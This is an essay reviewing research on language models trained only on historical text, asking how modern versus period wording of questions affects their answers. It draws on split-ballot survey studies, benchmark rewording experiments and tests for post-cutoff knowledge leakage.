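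Thierry Poibeau raises a problem that would remain even if every prompt were in perfect period English. In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026), he argues that these models represent the structure of surviving texts, with all the biases of the archive, and do not simulate past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" with separate levels for claims about texts, discourse and populations. In the case of the married teacher, a claim about texts would be that a certain sentence is a likely continuation in surviving print. A claim about discourse might be that opponents of married teachers usually appealed to the duties of a wife. The model's probabilities don't establish a claim about a population, such as "Most people in 1930 approved of the dismissals."

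Even with only the surviving texts, a historian can ask who wrote a pamphlet, for whom and against whom, and can compare it with a school board's minutes or a census. A cutoff model blends its sources, and its output doesn't show which ones it used. Good test scores don't solve this problem. Writing about text-based measurement of past psychology in general, Devereaux (2026) argues in *Success Without Measure* that a scoring system can succeed on evidence its own procedures selected without showing that it measures what people thought. Similarly, a benchmark made of period texts can show that a model predicts such texts, but not that it captures what people thought. Poibeau's argument therefore gives reason to doubt the hope, which Breen describes in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, of talking to "the collective consciousness of an era".

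### Sorting the questions

The dispute looks less absolute when applied to particular questions. A reasonable test, close to both Skinner's and Collingwood's, is whether an informed person of the time would have recognised the question as one people argued about, or at least could have. Some present-day questions have no period equivalent, some lose part of their meaning when put in period terms, and some can be asked unchanged.

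| | Present-day question | Closest period wording (1913) | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | Was the school board sexist? | None for the whole idea | The concept that connects the separate complaints is missing |
| Translation with loss | Should married couples have access to contraception? | Is it right for married persons to limit their families by artificial means? | "Access", with its suggestion of a service or a right, drops out |
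| Direct | Should murderers be hanged? | The same | Little in the wording, though the associations may differ |

"Sexism" is a hard case because readers in 1913 lacked both the word and a single concept covering personal bias, institutional rules and habits that nobody intends as unfair. They did know the phrase "sex prejudice", and suffragists would have recognised many of the things people now call sexist. A researcher could define sexism in the prompt, but the definition would be prompt-supplied information, and the answer would show how a model trained on old text continues from a modern definition.

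It is better to ask about the particular act. Collingwood mocked the idea that a "savage" faces "the eternal problem of obtaining food", when the actual problem is how to spear this fish. Similarly, the question before a school board in 1913 was whether a particular teacher kept her post after her wedding, not sexism in general.

If someone asks a historical model a question in present-day terms, it would be better for the model to express puzzlement than to give a verdict. Of the 866 questions in *Chronologic*, 62 test whether a model can express uncertainty or decline when an answer requires information unknown at the time. It is harder to test how a model handles a concept missing from its period, because scholars may disagree about whether the concept was missing.

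Contraception is different, because people in 1913 argued about it under other names. The term "birth control" dates from 1914, just after TypewriterLM's training text ends. Supporters spoke of "Neo-Malthusianism", and opponents of falling birth rates warned of "race suicide". Both terms are partisan, so putting a question in period language can replace a modern bias with an older one. From 1873, American federal law also banned mailing contraceptives or information about them, which discouraged people from printing a defence of them. Some answers are therefore missing from the corpus, however well the question is translated.

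Questions that need no translation are more common than Skinner's essay might suggest. *Chronologic* includes a question about what "can be affirmed about the fate of the soul after death", to be answered in a way that suits *The Theosophical Forum* in 1903, whose readers would hardly have found the question strange. Such questions offer the cleanest test of anachronistic framing, because a researcher can keep "Should murderers be hanged?" word for word and add only a five-point scale or an assistant chat format. If the model's answer changes, Collingwood's objection that the two versions are different questions is much weaker.

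A word used in both periods can still differ in meaning, as "traffic" did for the 1913 model, and this is harder for the researcher to notice than an obviously modern term. Which terms need translating also depends on the model's cutoff. "Birth control" needs translating for a 1913 model but not for a 1930 model.

The question about the married teacher is an intermediate case. Its period version leaves out the comparison with men that "gender discrimination" implies. Adding "when a man keeps his" restores the comparison in words that anyone in 1930 would have understood, but it also puts one side's best argument in the prompt.

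## What survey research shows about question wording and changing word meanings

Pollsters have tested how far a phrase like "when a man keeps his" can shift people's opinions. Their main tool is the split ballot, in which they randomly divide a sample in half, give each half a different wording, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the halves can be attributed to the wording.

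### Forbidding, not allowing, and "welfare"

Donald Rugg ran the best-known split ballot in 1940 and published it the next year. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* reports that half the sample heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and the other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them, although the two answers seem to mean the same thing. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) gives the figures as 62% and 46%. The two pairs agree if the lower one counts people with no opinion in the total. Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent.

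Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s. Support for suppressing the speeches had dropped by more than 20 points with either verb, but the gap between the verbs remained. So even a slanted question can measure a change in opinion if the slant stays the same. Klein and colleagues later found a larger gap than Rugg had, across 36 samples totaling 6,344 people.

The gap between "not allow" and "forbid" doesn't appear on every question. Frankovic reports two American results from 1989. In one, 32% of respondents would not allow marriages between blacks and whites, while 19% would forbid them. In the other, 35% would not allow a speech by an admitted communist, and 34% would forbid it. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) describes a meta-analysis in which the effect was large on average but varied so much between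 studies that some should find the reverse.

*The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* attributes the asymmetry to the last step of answering, when people translate their attitudes into "yes" or "no". On that account, people who hear the two versions have similar attitudes and both questions measure the same opinion, but people draw the line between "yes" and "no" in different places depending on the version they hear.

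Support for more spending was much higher when survey questions mentioned "the poor" instead of "welfare". In the 1984 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 24.6% of respondents said the country spent too little on "welfare", compared with 64.0% for "assistance to the poor" and 69.3% for "caring for the poor", according to Smith's 1987 paper *That Which We Call Welfare by Any Other Name Would Smell Sweeter*. The next year, the first two figures were 19.3% and 64.7%. Across all the surveys Smith compared, the gap between the poor and welfare wordings averaged 39 points.

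Smith found that answers to the two questions were about equally correlated with racial attitudes, which counts against the popular explanation that "welfare" had become a code word for race. But people who opposed more welfare spending were more likely to think their own taxes were too high, while people who opposed more spending on the poor were slightly less likely to think so. Smith concluded that "welfare" makes people think of waste and bureaucracy as well as need. The two wordings therefore measure somewhat different attitudes, and someone who saw only the welfare figure might conclude that Americans were callous toward the poor.

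The effect of a loaded word also depends on the audience. In 1974 Schuman and Presser asked either whether someone should be "allowed to speak" against religion or whether they should be "allowed the freedom to speak". The extra words raised approval from 65.8% to 71.7%. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated this with 23,370 people in 11 countries. They found the effect in five countries where freedom is an especially prominent value (the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands), but not in the other six.

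The same reasoning should apply to a cutoff model, although differences between countries are not the same as differences between centuries. The phrase "gender discrimination" might affect a 1930 model less than it would a modern reader, or in a different way. The size of a wording effect in living people is therefore a poor guide to its size in the model.

Listing possible answers also changes how people respond. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe an experiment on what people most want from a job. When the interviewer showed five options, 59.1% picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When people answered in their own words, 21.3% gave an equivalent answer, and nearly 60% of the replies fit none of the five options. Men valued pay and advancement more than women did, but only among people who saw the list.

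Kalton and Schuman also point out that split-ballot experiments can show that two wordings get different answers, but usually not which wording is better, because there is no external record of what someone really thinks about an issue like free speech. Likewise, if a cutoff model answers the modern and period versions of a question differently, that alone doesn't make the period answer the right one.

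### Keeping an old question or changing it

A survey that runs for decades has a version of the cutoff model's problem, because English changes over that time. Pollsters have a maxim that if you want to measure change, you shouldn't change the measure, since they can't tell a change of opinion from the effect of new words. But if they keep a question as it is, the old words may come to mean something else.

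In *Free speech* (2024), Mchangama and Geer report asking 1,000 Americans in June 2024 the same questions, word for word, that 3,500 Americans had answered in November 1939. In both years only about half agreed that anybody should be allowed to speak on any subject at any time. Despite this apparent stability over 85 years, the two groups who agreed could have been agreeing to rather different things. Someone in 1939 probably pictured a man on a platform or on the radio, while someone in 2024 may have pictured a social media account.

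Questions about race are the standard example of survey wording that changed over time. In 1958 Gallup asked Americans whether they approved of marriage between "white and colored people", and 4% did. By 1968 the wording was "whites and nonwhites", and 20% approved. Gallup later used "blacks and whites", and approval rose from 48% in 1991 to 94% in 2021. The rise since 1991 is far too large for small wording changes to explain. The 16-point rise between 1958 and 1968 is harder to interpret because both the wording and the country changed in that decade.

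Different terms for the same racial group aren't interchangeable. Hall, Phillips and Townsend (2015), in *A Rose by Any Other Name?*, found that white Americans associated "Black" with lower social status than "African-American" and reacted more negatively to it, though both labels were current and polite at the time. The experiment can't show how the word "colored" affected answers in 1958, when many people considered it the courteous term.

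For a 1930 model, the polite words are "colored" and "Negro". *The New York Times* began capitalising "Negro" in 1930 as a mark of respect, and many readers then would have found "black" ruder. A present-day researcher who writes "Black Americans" to be polite may therefore give the model a cue of disrespect. Many people would now be uncomfortable typing the words that suit the period.

Dictionaries are only partly helpful for checking what a word meant in the past. Smith looked up "welfare" in nine of them. The sense of organised help for the disadvantaged dated only from 1904, and the sense of relief payments wasn't recognised until the mid-1960s. "Does the government spend too little on welfare?" would therefore be an odd question in 1913 and might mean spending on general well-being. None of the nine dictionaries recorded the word's bad reputation, which lowered support for spending by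 some 40 points in Smith's surveys. A researcher who checks only that a word existed before the cutoff could miss such connotations.

When a survey question's wording changes, pollsters can connect the old series to the new by asking each wording to a random half of the sample for a year and adjusting for the difference. This requires a period in which both wordings are natural. English from 1930 and English from 2040 share no such period, but researchers might be able to link them through a series of shorter overlaps. For example, Ranke-4B has versions with several cutoffs, so a researcher could compare two terms in the versions trained on text that uses both.

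### Anchoring vignettes

Even when everyone understands the words, people may use an answer scale differently. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray, Salomon and Tandon (2004) asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five answers ran from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexicans had recently voted out a party after about seventy years in power, and China had no competitive national elections.

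King and colleagues' remedy was the anchoring vignette, a short story about an invented person whom every respondent rates on the same scale. One man in their stories lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, and suffers in silence. If a respondent thinks that this man has "some say", then "some say" is a very low standard, and the respondent's rating of their own situation should be interpreted by that standard. When King and colleagues placed each respondent relative to the vignettes, the order of the two countries reversed.

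Here is the method with invented numbers. Two people, one in 1930 and one in 2040, rate how severely their local school punishes pupils, from 1 (not severely) to 5 (very severely). They also rate two stories.

| | Person in 1930 | Person in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Story A: a pupil stays in for ten minutes after class | 1 | 3 |
| Story B: a teacher canes a pupil for talking | 2 | 5 |
| Own school | 2 | 3 |
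| Own school's place among the stories | level with B | level with A |

By the raw ratings, 2 and 3, the school of 2040 is more severe than the school of 1930. Comparing the schools with the stories reverses that order, since the 1930 school is as severe as caning and the 2040 school is only as severe as detention. Each school gets a rank based on this comparison. With two stories, the five possible ranks are below A (1), level with A (2), between A and B (3), level with B (4), and above B (5). The 1930 school gets 4 and the 2040 school gets 2. In general, *n* stories give 2*n* + 1 ranks.

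The method assumes that people apply the scale to the stories the same way they apply it to themselves, and that everyone reads each story as describing the same level of the same thing. The second assumption is hard to meet across a century. A parent in 1930 might have read story B as ordinary discipline and not thought about severity at all. That parent would be interpreting the story differently, not just using the number 5 more strictly.

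Vignettes also can't correct for a change in a word's meaning. If a 1913 model takes "traffic" to mean commerce, it may consistently rate every story about traffic as a story about commerce. Vignettes are best suited to questions of degree, where the concept is shared and only the standard has changed. A researcher could give the same stories to a cutoff model and to people in 2040.

### Questionnaires for models of past centuries

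Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed using historical language models as stand-in participants in behavioural science. For example, researchers could compare how cooperatively Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese would play economic games, in which players typically divide money with a stranger. These games are modern research tools, and a Roman corpus contains little like them.

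Varnum discussed the bias of the surviving texts in an interview with Scientific American. Researchers could run the models through experiments and surveys, then weight the responses, much as pollsters count an under-represented group more heavily. They could also check the results against other historical records. These are sensible ways to account for who wrote the corpus, but weighting can't remove an effect of the question, because every simulated respondent got the same one. Comparing the answers with independent records could reveal such an effect, though mostly for subjects on which historians already have good evidence.

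Qiu and colleagues measured the values of their 18 models by computing 19 numbers for each. Ten cover basic moral rules, such as those against killing and deceiving, and five cover "moral foundations" from present-day psychology, such as loyalty and purity. The other four cover worldviews labelled traditional, modern, postmodern and integrated, so every model gets a postmodern score, including the 13th-century one.

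Using the same scheme throughout makes sense because two lists of numbers are comparable only if they measure the same things. Pollsters keep their questions the same for this reason, but the drawback is much greater over nine centuries than over a few decades. When the scores of two centuries differ, the values in the texts may have changed, or the models may have understood the items differently. Items about killing probably keep their meaning better than items about worldviews.

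### How present-day models answer surveys

Researchers have tested wording effects much more thoroughly on modern models than on cutoff models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that the order of the answers matters. It reversed the answer scale for half of the samples and converted the replies back, and the mean answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study suggests that the model's size, 3.5 billion parameters, may explain how large the effect was. GPT-1900 and Ranke-4B are about the same size.

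A larger model did better on average but not on every question. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) scored items from a test of social bias, each with the options in three different positions. Keeping the options in one fixed position changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a definite answer when only the positions changed. A researcher who averages hundreds of items might not notice these switches, but a historian who asks one question about married teachers could get a different answer depending on the order of the options.

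Models may also simply prefer one answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) asked 16 models whether using a given tool would be a wise choice, and they leaned toward "No". The study then reversed the question in three ways, for instance by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" now meant going ahead. Four models still leaned toward "No" in all three versions, so their apparent caution was a preference for that word. The other 12 stayed cautious. When the study paraphrased the question without reversing it, at least 15 of the 16 models stayed cautious each time.

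People tend to agree too easily with survey statements. Kalton and Schuman describe a pair of opposite statements about crime. When the statement blamed individuals more than social conditions, 59.6% agreed, but when it blamed social conditions more, only 43.2% disagreed. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for the same habit by asking each item in a neutral form, as a yes/no question, and as a request to agree or disagree. The models leaned toward "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. Corrections that pollsters developed for people who say yes too easily could therefore make a model's results worse.

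Forcing a model to choose an answer can also produce misleading percentages. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) took the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a small tuned model and rescaled them to add up to 100%. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, nearly all the probability was on a single combination of answers. Changing which label stood for which answer also altered some of the study's conclusions. Kang warns against treating such probabilities as the distribution of answers in a survey. If a tuned cutoff model gives 99% to "Yes, she ought to give up her post", that may only mean that tuning has trained the model to put nearly all the probability on one answer.

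Studies disagree about how forced choice affects answers. *GYROval* (2026) reviews some work in which models' choices became close to random after correction for order and labels. In other work it reviews, cultural differences grew once the models could answer freely, or the formats differed little. It also cites a comparison of ten models in which the probability of the whole answer text was the most robust measure.

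That last finding favours likelihood scoring, provided the researcher scores the words of each answer rather than a letter such as "B". *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) notes that the letter a model ranks first often differs from the answer it writes out, and that this mismatch is larger in models that are worse at following instructions. Base cutoff models have had no instruction tuning, so they should be especially prone to it.

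### From people to cutoff models

Comparing two wordings of a question is easier with a model than with people. Pollsters split their samples because a person who has just heard "forbid" will remember it when asked about "allow". A model doesn't retain earlier questions unless they are in the prompt, so a researcher can ask the same model both versions in separate prompts and compare the answers directly.

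Putting several questions into one conversation gives up this advantage. Kang cites a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% when they had just been asked about Al Gore. Gore got 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. The gap between the two men was therefore 18 points when each was asked about first, but only 3 points when each was asked about second. A chat with talkie that moves from votes for women to married teachers could produce a similar order effect.

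Human respondents can also say that they don't know, although many need encouragement. Kalton and Schuman report that when interviewers asked about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of, 30% of people gave an opinion. When the interviewers offered "no opinion" as a choice, the share fell to 10% or less. Likelihood scoring is like an interview without that choice, because it always ranks some answer first. Adding an answer such as "I have not heard of it" at least gives the model that choice.

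People shade their answers in interviews to look good. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that models also give more socially desirable answers when the context suggests that someone is evaluating them. One explanation is that a modern model infers the kind of text from the form of the question, and its training data includes plenty about personality tests and how people fill them in. A 1913 model's training data does not, so the model might treat a numbered list of answers as something else, perhaps a school examination with one correct answer.

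For the same reason, "forbid" and "allow" may not affect a cutoff model as they affected Rugg's respondents. Rugg's question suits talkie unusually well because he asked it ten years after the model's cutoff, and every word in it was ordinary English in 1930. A researcher could easily give the model both versions and measure how much its answer changes when neither contains an anachronism. Unless switching from a period wording to a modern one changes the answer clearly more than that, there is little reason to attribute the change to anachronism.

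## Experiments that reword test questions into period English

Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison with TypewriterLM, their 1913 model, but tested common sense instead of moral questions. They used HellaSwag, a standard benchmark in modern English. Each item describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four endings, one of them sensible. If a man ties a fly to his fishing line, for example, the right ending might have him cast it into the river. Likelihood scoring picks the model's answer, and random guessing would get 25% right.

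A model trained on old text might do badly on such items because the scene involves something from after the cutoff, or because it describes an ordinary activity in unfamiliar prose. Luo and colleagues tried to separate these causes by changing the test in two steps.

### Moving everyday scenes to before 1800

The experiment began with all 10,042 items in the benchmark's validation set. A keyword filter removed items that required knowledge or culture from after 1800. That left 5,362 items on topics such as cooking, animal care, fishing and family life, still in their original wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, then moved the scenes to before 1800, with instructions to keep the subject and difficulty the same. "Baking cookies" could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 rewritten items.

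The table gives the percentage of right answers. It includes two modern models for comparison: GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba released in 2025.

| Model | Original | Later topics removed | Rewritten | Change from second to third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 36.1 | 36.2 | 40.0 | +3.8 |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 32.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 | +3.7 |
| talkie (1930) | 49.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | +1.1 (not significant) |
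| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8 | 48.2 | 41.2 | −7.0 |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9 | 66.2 | 54.0 | −12.2 |

Removing questions about later topics barely changed most models' scores. Judging by the table, TypewriterLM answered about 36.0% of the removed questions correctly and 36.2% of the rest. HellaSwag questions are mostly about what people do next with ordinary objects. A model that has never read about skateboards may still work out that someone who steps onto one is about to move. Alternatively, the model may be so weak that it does just as badly on familiar topics such as fishing.

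Talkie was the exception, getting about 48% of the removed items right and 51.2% of the rest, a significant difference. It was the strongest of the three cutoff models, so it may have been the only one good enough for missing knowledge to lower its score much.

The rewriting had a larger effect. TypewriterLM gained 3.8 points and Qwen3-4B lost 12.2, so Qwen3-4B's lead shrank from 30.0 points on the filtered items to 14.0 on the rewritten ones. GPT-2 XL's lead over TypewriterLM shrank from 12.0 points to 1.2.

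Models trained on old text scored higher on the rewritten questions and models trained on recent text scored lower, as one would expect if the match between a question's language and a model's training text matters. If the rewriting had simply made the questions easier or harder, all five models' scores should have moved in the same direction.

Prose style can matter a lot in a multiple-choice test, even though all four endings of an item are in the same modern idiom and it doesn't directly favour any of them. A model that has trouble following the opening has less to go on when it compares the endings. Unfamiliar prose also affects every item, while the keyword filter could only help with items that mentioned something recent.

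Talkie's small gain may reflect a mismatch of dates, since the rewritten scenes take place more than a century before talkie's cutoff, and English prose of the 1920s is fairly close to today's. With about 2,000 items, chance alone could also produce a change of about a point. A version rewritten into the English of 1925 would test talkie more fairly.

### Why the size of the effect is uncertain

The 3.8-point gain comes from comparing scores on two different sets of items. TypewriterLM scored 36.2% on 5,362 items in their original wording and 40.0% on the 2,048 that were reworded. Luo and colleagues don't explain why the other 3,314 have no reworded version. If the reworded items were easier to begin with, part of the gain is not due to wording. Their significance tests avoid this problem by comparing the two versions of the same 2,048 items, but they don't report the scores from that comparison.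 The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size.

The modern models also lost more than the cutoff models gained, so the rewriting may have made the items harder for all the models. If period wording helps TypewriterLM exactly as much as it hurts Qwen3-4B, and the added difficulty lowers both scores equally, then the wording effect would be 8.0 points in each direction and the difficulty effect would be a loss of 4.2 points (−4.2 + 8.0 = 3.8 and −4.2 − 8.0 = −12.2). On those assumptions, the table understates how much TypewriterLM benefits from period wording. But there is no evidence in the data that the effects are symmetrical, and a strong model has more points to lose.

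Claude, a modern model, wrote the period versions, so they may be pastiche. Luo and colleagues describe the target inconsistently, as both a time before 1800 and the prose style of the 1800s. Claude may also have made the items easier as it rewrote them, for instance by making wrong endings more obviously wrong. By itself, that would have helped the modern models too, so it can't explain their losses, but it could explain some of the cutoff models' gain.

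The rewording also changed setting and style together. "Baking biscuits at the hearth" replaces a modern kitchen with an old one and also uses an older phrase. Two more versions would separate these changes, one describing the hearth in plain modern English and one describing the modern kitchen in old prose. Rewording the question about the married teacher has the same problem. Dropping "gender discrimination" changes both the idiom and the concept, so a difference between the answers wouldn't show which change mattered.

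### Talkie and its modern twin

Qwen3-4B is a rough comparison for TypewriterLM because the two differ in size, design and amount of training as well as in the age of their training text. Levine and colleagues made a closer comparison for talkie, their 1930 model. They trained a model of the same design on present-day web text, using the same amount of computation, and gave both models standard benchmarks of language understanding, numeracy and knowledge.

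Talkie did about as well as its twin on core language understanding and numeracy, but worse on knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would have been anachronistic in 1930, the knowledge gap roughly halved.

Removing later topics therefore mattered a good deal here, though it had hardly mattered for TypewriterLM on HellaSwag. Text from before 1931 doesn't explain how a transistor works, so rewording a question about transistors can't make it answerable from that text, but a model may still be able to solve a HellaSwag item about an unfamiliar object from the rest of the scene.

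Levine and colleagues suspect that the other half of the gap comes from poor machine transcription and a different mix of subjects in the old corpus. Modern wording could also be a cause, but their comparison doesn't test this because they removed questions without rewriting the ones they kept.

*Chronologic* tested the same pair of models on material that needed no rewriting, because nearly all its correct answers come from texts of 1831 to 1930. Each question has three to seven wrong answers, some of them factually wrong and others in a style that doesn't fit the period. By likelihood scoring, base talkie beat its twin on all three kinds of question:

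| Kind of question | talkie | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Missing phrases and sentences | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Short passages for a given context | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 34.1% |

So the twin that did better on modern tests did worse on period ones. This supports the HellaSwag result without relying on Claude's version of old prose.

Qwen 2.5, a larger modern model with 72 billion parameters, did no better at filling in missing text. It got 10.8% of those questions right, while guessing would have got at least 12.5%. A model can score below chance only if something draws it toward the wrong answers, in this case probably their modern phrasing. Conversely, a 1930 model offered one answer in period English and another in modern English might prefer the period one regardless of its content.

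### Telling an echo from a leak

Luo and colleagues also varied the date of the subject while keeping the language modern. Their History-Event test uses descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia's timelines. They first measured how improbable the descriptions were under each model, in bits per byte. TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 for events before its cutoff and 1.604 for later ones, and base talkie averaged 1.138 and 1.605. The average for Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed roughly flat across the decades.

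Since Wikipedia describes the events of 1750 and 1950 in much the same English, wording can't easily explain the rise. But even events from before its cutoff were harder for TypewriterLM to predict (1.235) than events up to 2023 were for Llama (0.855). Some of that difference may come from the modern wording and some from TypewriterLM being a weaker model.

The second part of the test checks whether a model can recall an event. The prompt describes the event, asks whether the model knows about it, and asks for an explanation and the year. A model trained only on text up to 1913 could therefore answer that the Civil Rights Act ended segregation in America just by repeating the description.

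To avoid counting such echoes, Luo and colleagues dropped the 196 events whose descriptions contained a year. They then had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a modern model, answer the remaining questions, and kept the 1,744 events its answers clearly showed knowledge of. The same model graded the historical models' answers. Each grading prompt included the event's description, the correct year, Gemini's earlier answer as a reference, and an instruction not to treat restating the description as evidence of knowledge.

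Under the strict standard, an answer earns credit only if it gives the right year and some correct, specific information that the description didn't contain. Under the relaxed standard, an answer earns credit for any correct detail beyond the description, including the date.

The early version of TypewriterLM met both standards with its answer about the Civil Rights Act. The part about segregation earned no credit, but the model also gave the year, 1964, and mentioned the removal of barriers to social services and schools, neither of which was in the question. The current version doesn't reproduce the answer exactly.

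An answer can also mix leaked knowledge with invention. When told only that the New Deal began in America, an earlier run of talkie gave the correct year, 1933, and added that Congress had set up a national economic council to plan reconstruction. The year suggests leakage, but the council seems more like a plausible guess. The strict standard requires correct details so that such guesses don't count.

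Across all the historical models, at most 0.1% of events from after the cutoff met the strict standard and at most 0.9% met the relaxed one. That is about one of 1,168 events for TypewriterLM and about nine of 1,025 for talkie.

These low rates are only partly reassuring, because the models also recall few of the events they should know. The version of TypewriterLM tuned on the larger set of examples met the relaxed standard on 20.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.6% of later ones. If the model recalled leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, its corpus would cover about 3% of the later events (0.6 divided by 0.203). It probably recalls leaked events less readily, since they appear less often in the corpus, so the true share could be higher. The test also favours events that Gemini knows well.

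How well a model appears to know the past depends partly on how it is tested. Tuning greatly improved talkie's recall on this test. But on *Chronologic*'s knowledge and inference questions, which used likelihood scoring and didn't require the model to write anything, tuning lowered talkie's score from 44.0% to 25.1%. The version of a model best suited to conversation may therefore be a poor choice for likelihood scoring.

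### The missing test on moral questions

All of these experiments measure skill, knowledge or fit to a period's language, not moral judgment. The ending of a scene about baking biscuits and the date of the Civil Rights Act can be marked right or wrong, but there is no answer key for whether a married teacher should have kept her post in 1913. A model can understand that question perfectly and still give a verdict that depends on its wording. The 3.8-point gain on HellaSwag makes this dependence more plausible, since it shows that wording affects how well a model understands a scene, but it doesn't show that any verdict would change.

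The History-Event test has the same limit. It checks facts that are right or wrong, so it can't reveal leaked social values, which Luo and colleagues call "difficult to detect".

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that asks a cutoff model the same moral questions in both modern and period wording, though two studies come fairly close.

In 2024, Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, in *How BERT Speaks Shakespearean English?*, gave 60 fill-in-the-blank sentences to three versions of BERT, an older type of language model that guesses a missing word from the words on both sides. One sentence, "Should men who are known sexual ___ be given a platform?", resembled a present-day moral question. The researchers looked at each model's five most likely words. Standard BERT gave 72% of the probability to "orientation" and the rest to words such as "misconduct" and "harassment".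 MacBERTh, which was trained on texts from 1500 to 1950, gave 49% to "-ists", which would make "sexualists", and the rest to "offenders", "characters", "drunkards" and "delinquents".

Cuscito and colleagues rated each word from −1 for Early Modern English to 1 for modern English, then averaged the ratings, weighted by each model's probabilities. Standard BERT scored 1.00 on this sentence and MacBERTh scored 0.03. These scores measure the age of the language, and neither model had to judge whether anyone deserved a platform. But if a historical model reads that question as being about drunkards, it will answer a question about drunkards.

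Language can also change without changing the meaning. Given "Have you come ___ to torment us before the time?", standard BERT preferred "here" and MacBERTh preferred "hither". A study of moral questions would have to distinguish such differences in wording from changes in verdict.

The other study, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), put moral questions to talkie to test whether talking to such a model changes how people see the past. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talkie or to GPT-5.5, a modern model from OpenAI, and had them predict the model's moral judgments. Before the task, both groups thought on average that people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do today. Afterward, that belief had disappeared in the talkie group and hardly changed in the GPT-5.5 group.

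Yakura and colleagues turned 12 old poll questions into unfinished sentences. A 1936 Gallup question, for instance, asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The new version described "a married woman taking a paying job" in that situation and left the model to complete the sentence with a judgement. They kept moral words out of the sentences, so a 1969 question about whether premarital relations were wrong became "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". They also chose acts that readers in both 1930 and 2026 would recognise, so a question about "the birth control movement" became a sentence about married couples limiting the number of their children.

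The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12 items. Since both got the same sentences, this reflects a difference between the models and does not measure a wording gap. The number also overstates how much the models disagree in general, because Yakura and colleagues picked contested subjects, including some on which American opinion had changed greatly. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 first attempts, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Talkie gave answers on both sides about euthanasia and about hitting children.

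They also compared talkie's usual verdict on each of the eight Gallup items with the oldest available poll, and the two agreed on five. Random guessing would match at least five about 36% of the time. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that talkie matched opinion in 1930.

The study's failed drafts are the most relevant evidence. One sentence began "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", and talkie interpreted it as being about childbirth. A present-day reader understands at once that "end a pregnancy" is a euphemism for abortion. If talkie had completed the sentence with "natural" or "blessed", a careless researcher might have recorded a 1930 model as approving of abortion. Yakura and colleagues changed the phrase to "deliberately end a pregnancy". When a sentence about public relief began with the amount of money spent, talkie completed it with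 a word like "large" instead of a moral judgment.

Even a successful sentence can leave the verdict unclear. Talkie's chosen answer on marriage between people of different races was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". This answer predicts how such marriages turn out, and counting it as moral disapproval takes some interpretation.

Small changes in the prompt also affected the reasons talkie gave. When the sentence continued with "because", talkie repeated its verdict as the reason, but it didn't when a new sentence began with "The reason is that". An instruction to avoid circular reasoning didn't help, and words from the instruction appeared in the answers. Yakura and colleagues warn that choices about prompts and items can themselves produce the contrast that a study reports.

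The researchers wrote two to five candidate sentences for each question and ran talkie on all of them. They describe the candidates that failed on grammar or meaning, but don't say whether talkie's verdict ever differed between two usable candidates. That comparison would have shown only how much talkie's verdicts vary between neutral wordings, because none of the candidates was supposed to contain a modern moral term.

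## Experiments that ask a model to speak as a writer of the past

A researcher can also ask a question in modern English and tell the model to answer as someone from the past, such as a school inspector in 1913. Göttlich and colleagues, who made Ranke-4B, imply that their models don't need to adopt a voice, writing on the project's page that time-locked models "don't roleplay; they embody their training data". Their 1913 model has no information about the First World War because its training texts don't cover it. When asked about the gravest dangers to peace, it answers with tensions in the Balkans or Austro-German ambitions.

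This is mostly right as a claim about knowledge. A modern model playing someone from 1913 has to keep the First World War out of its answers, and later historians and novelists wrote much of its training text about 1913. A model whose training text ends in 1913 has no later knowledge to keep out, except what it learned from any later text that leaked into the training data.

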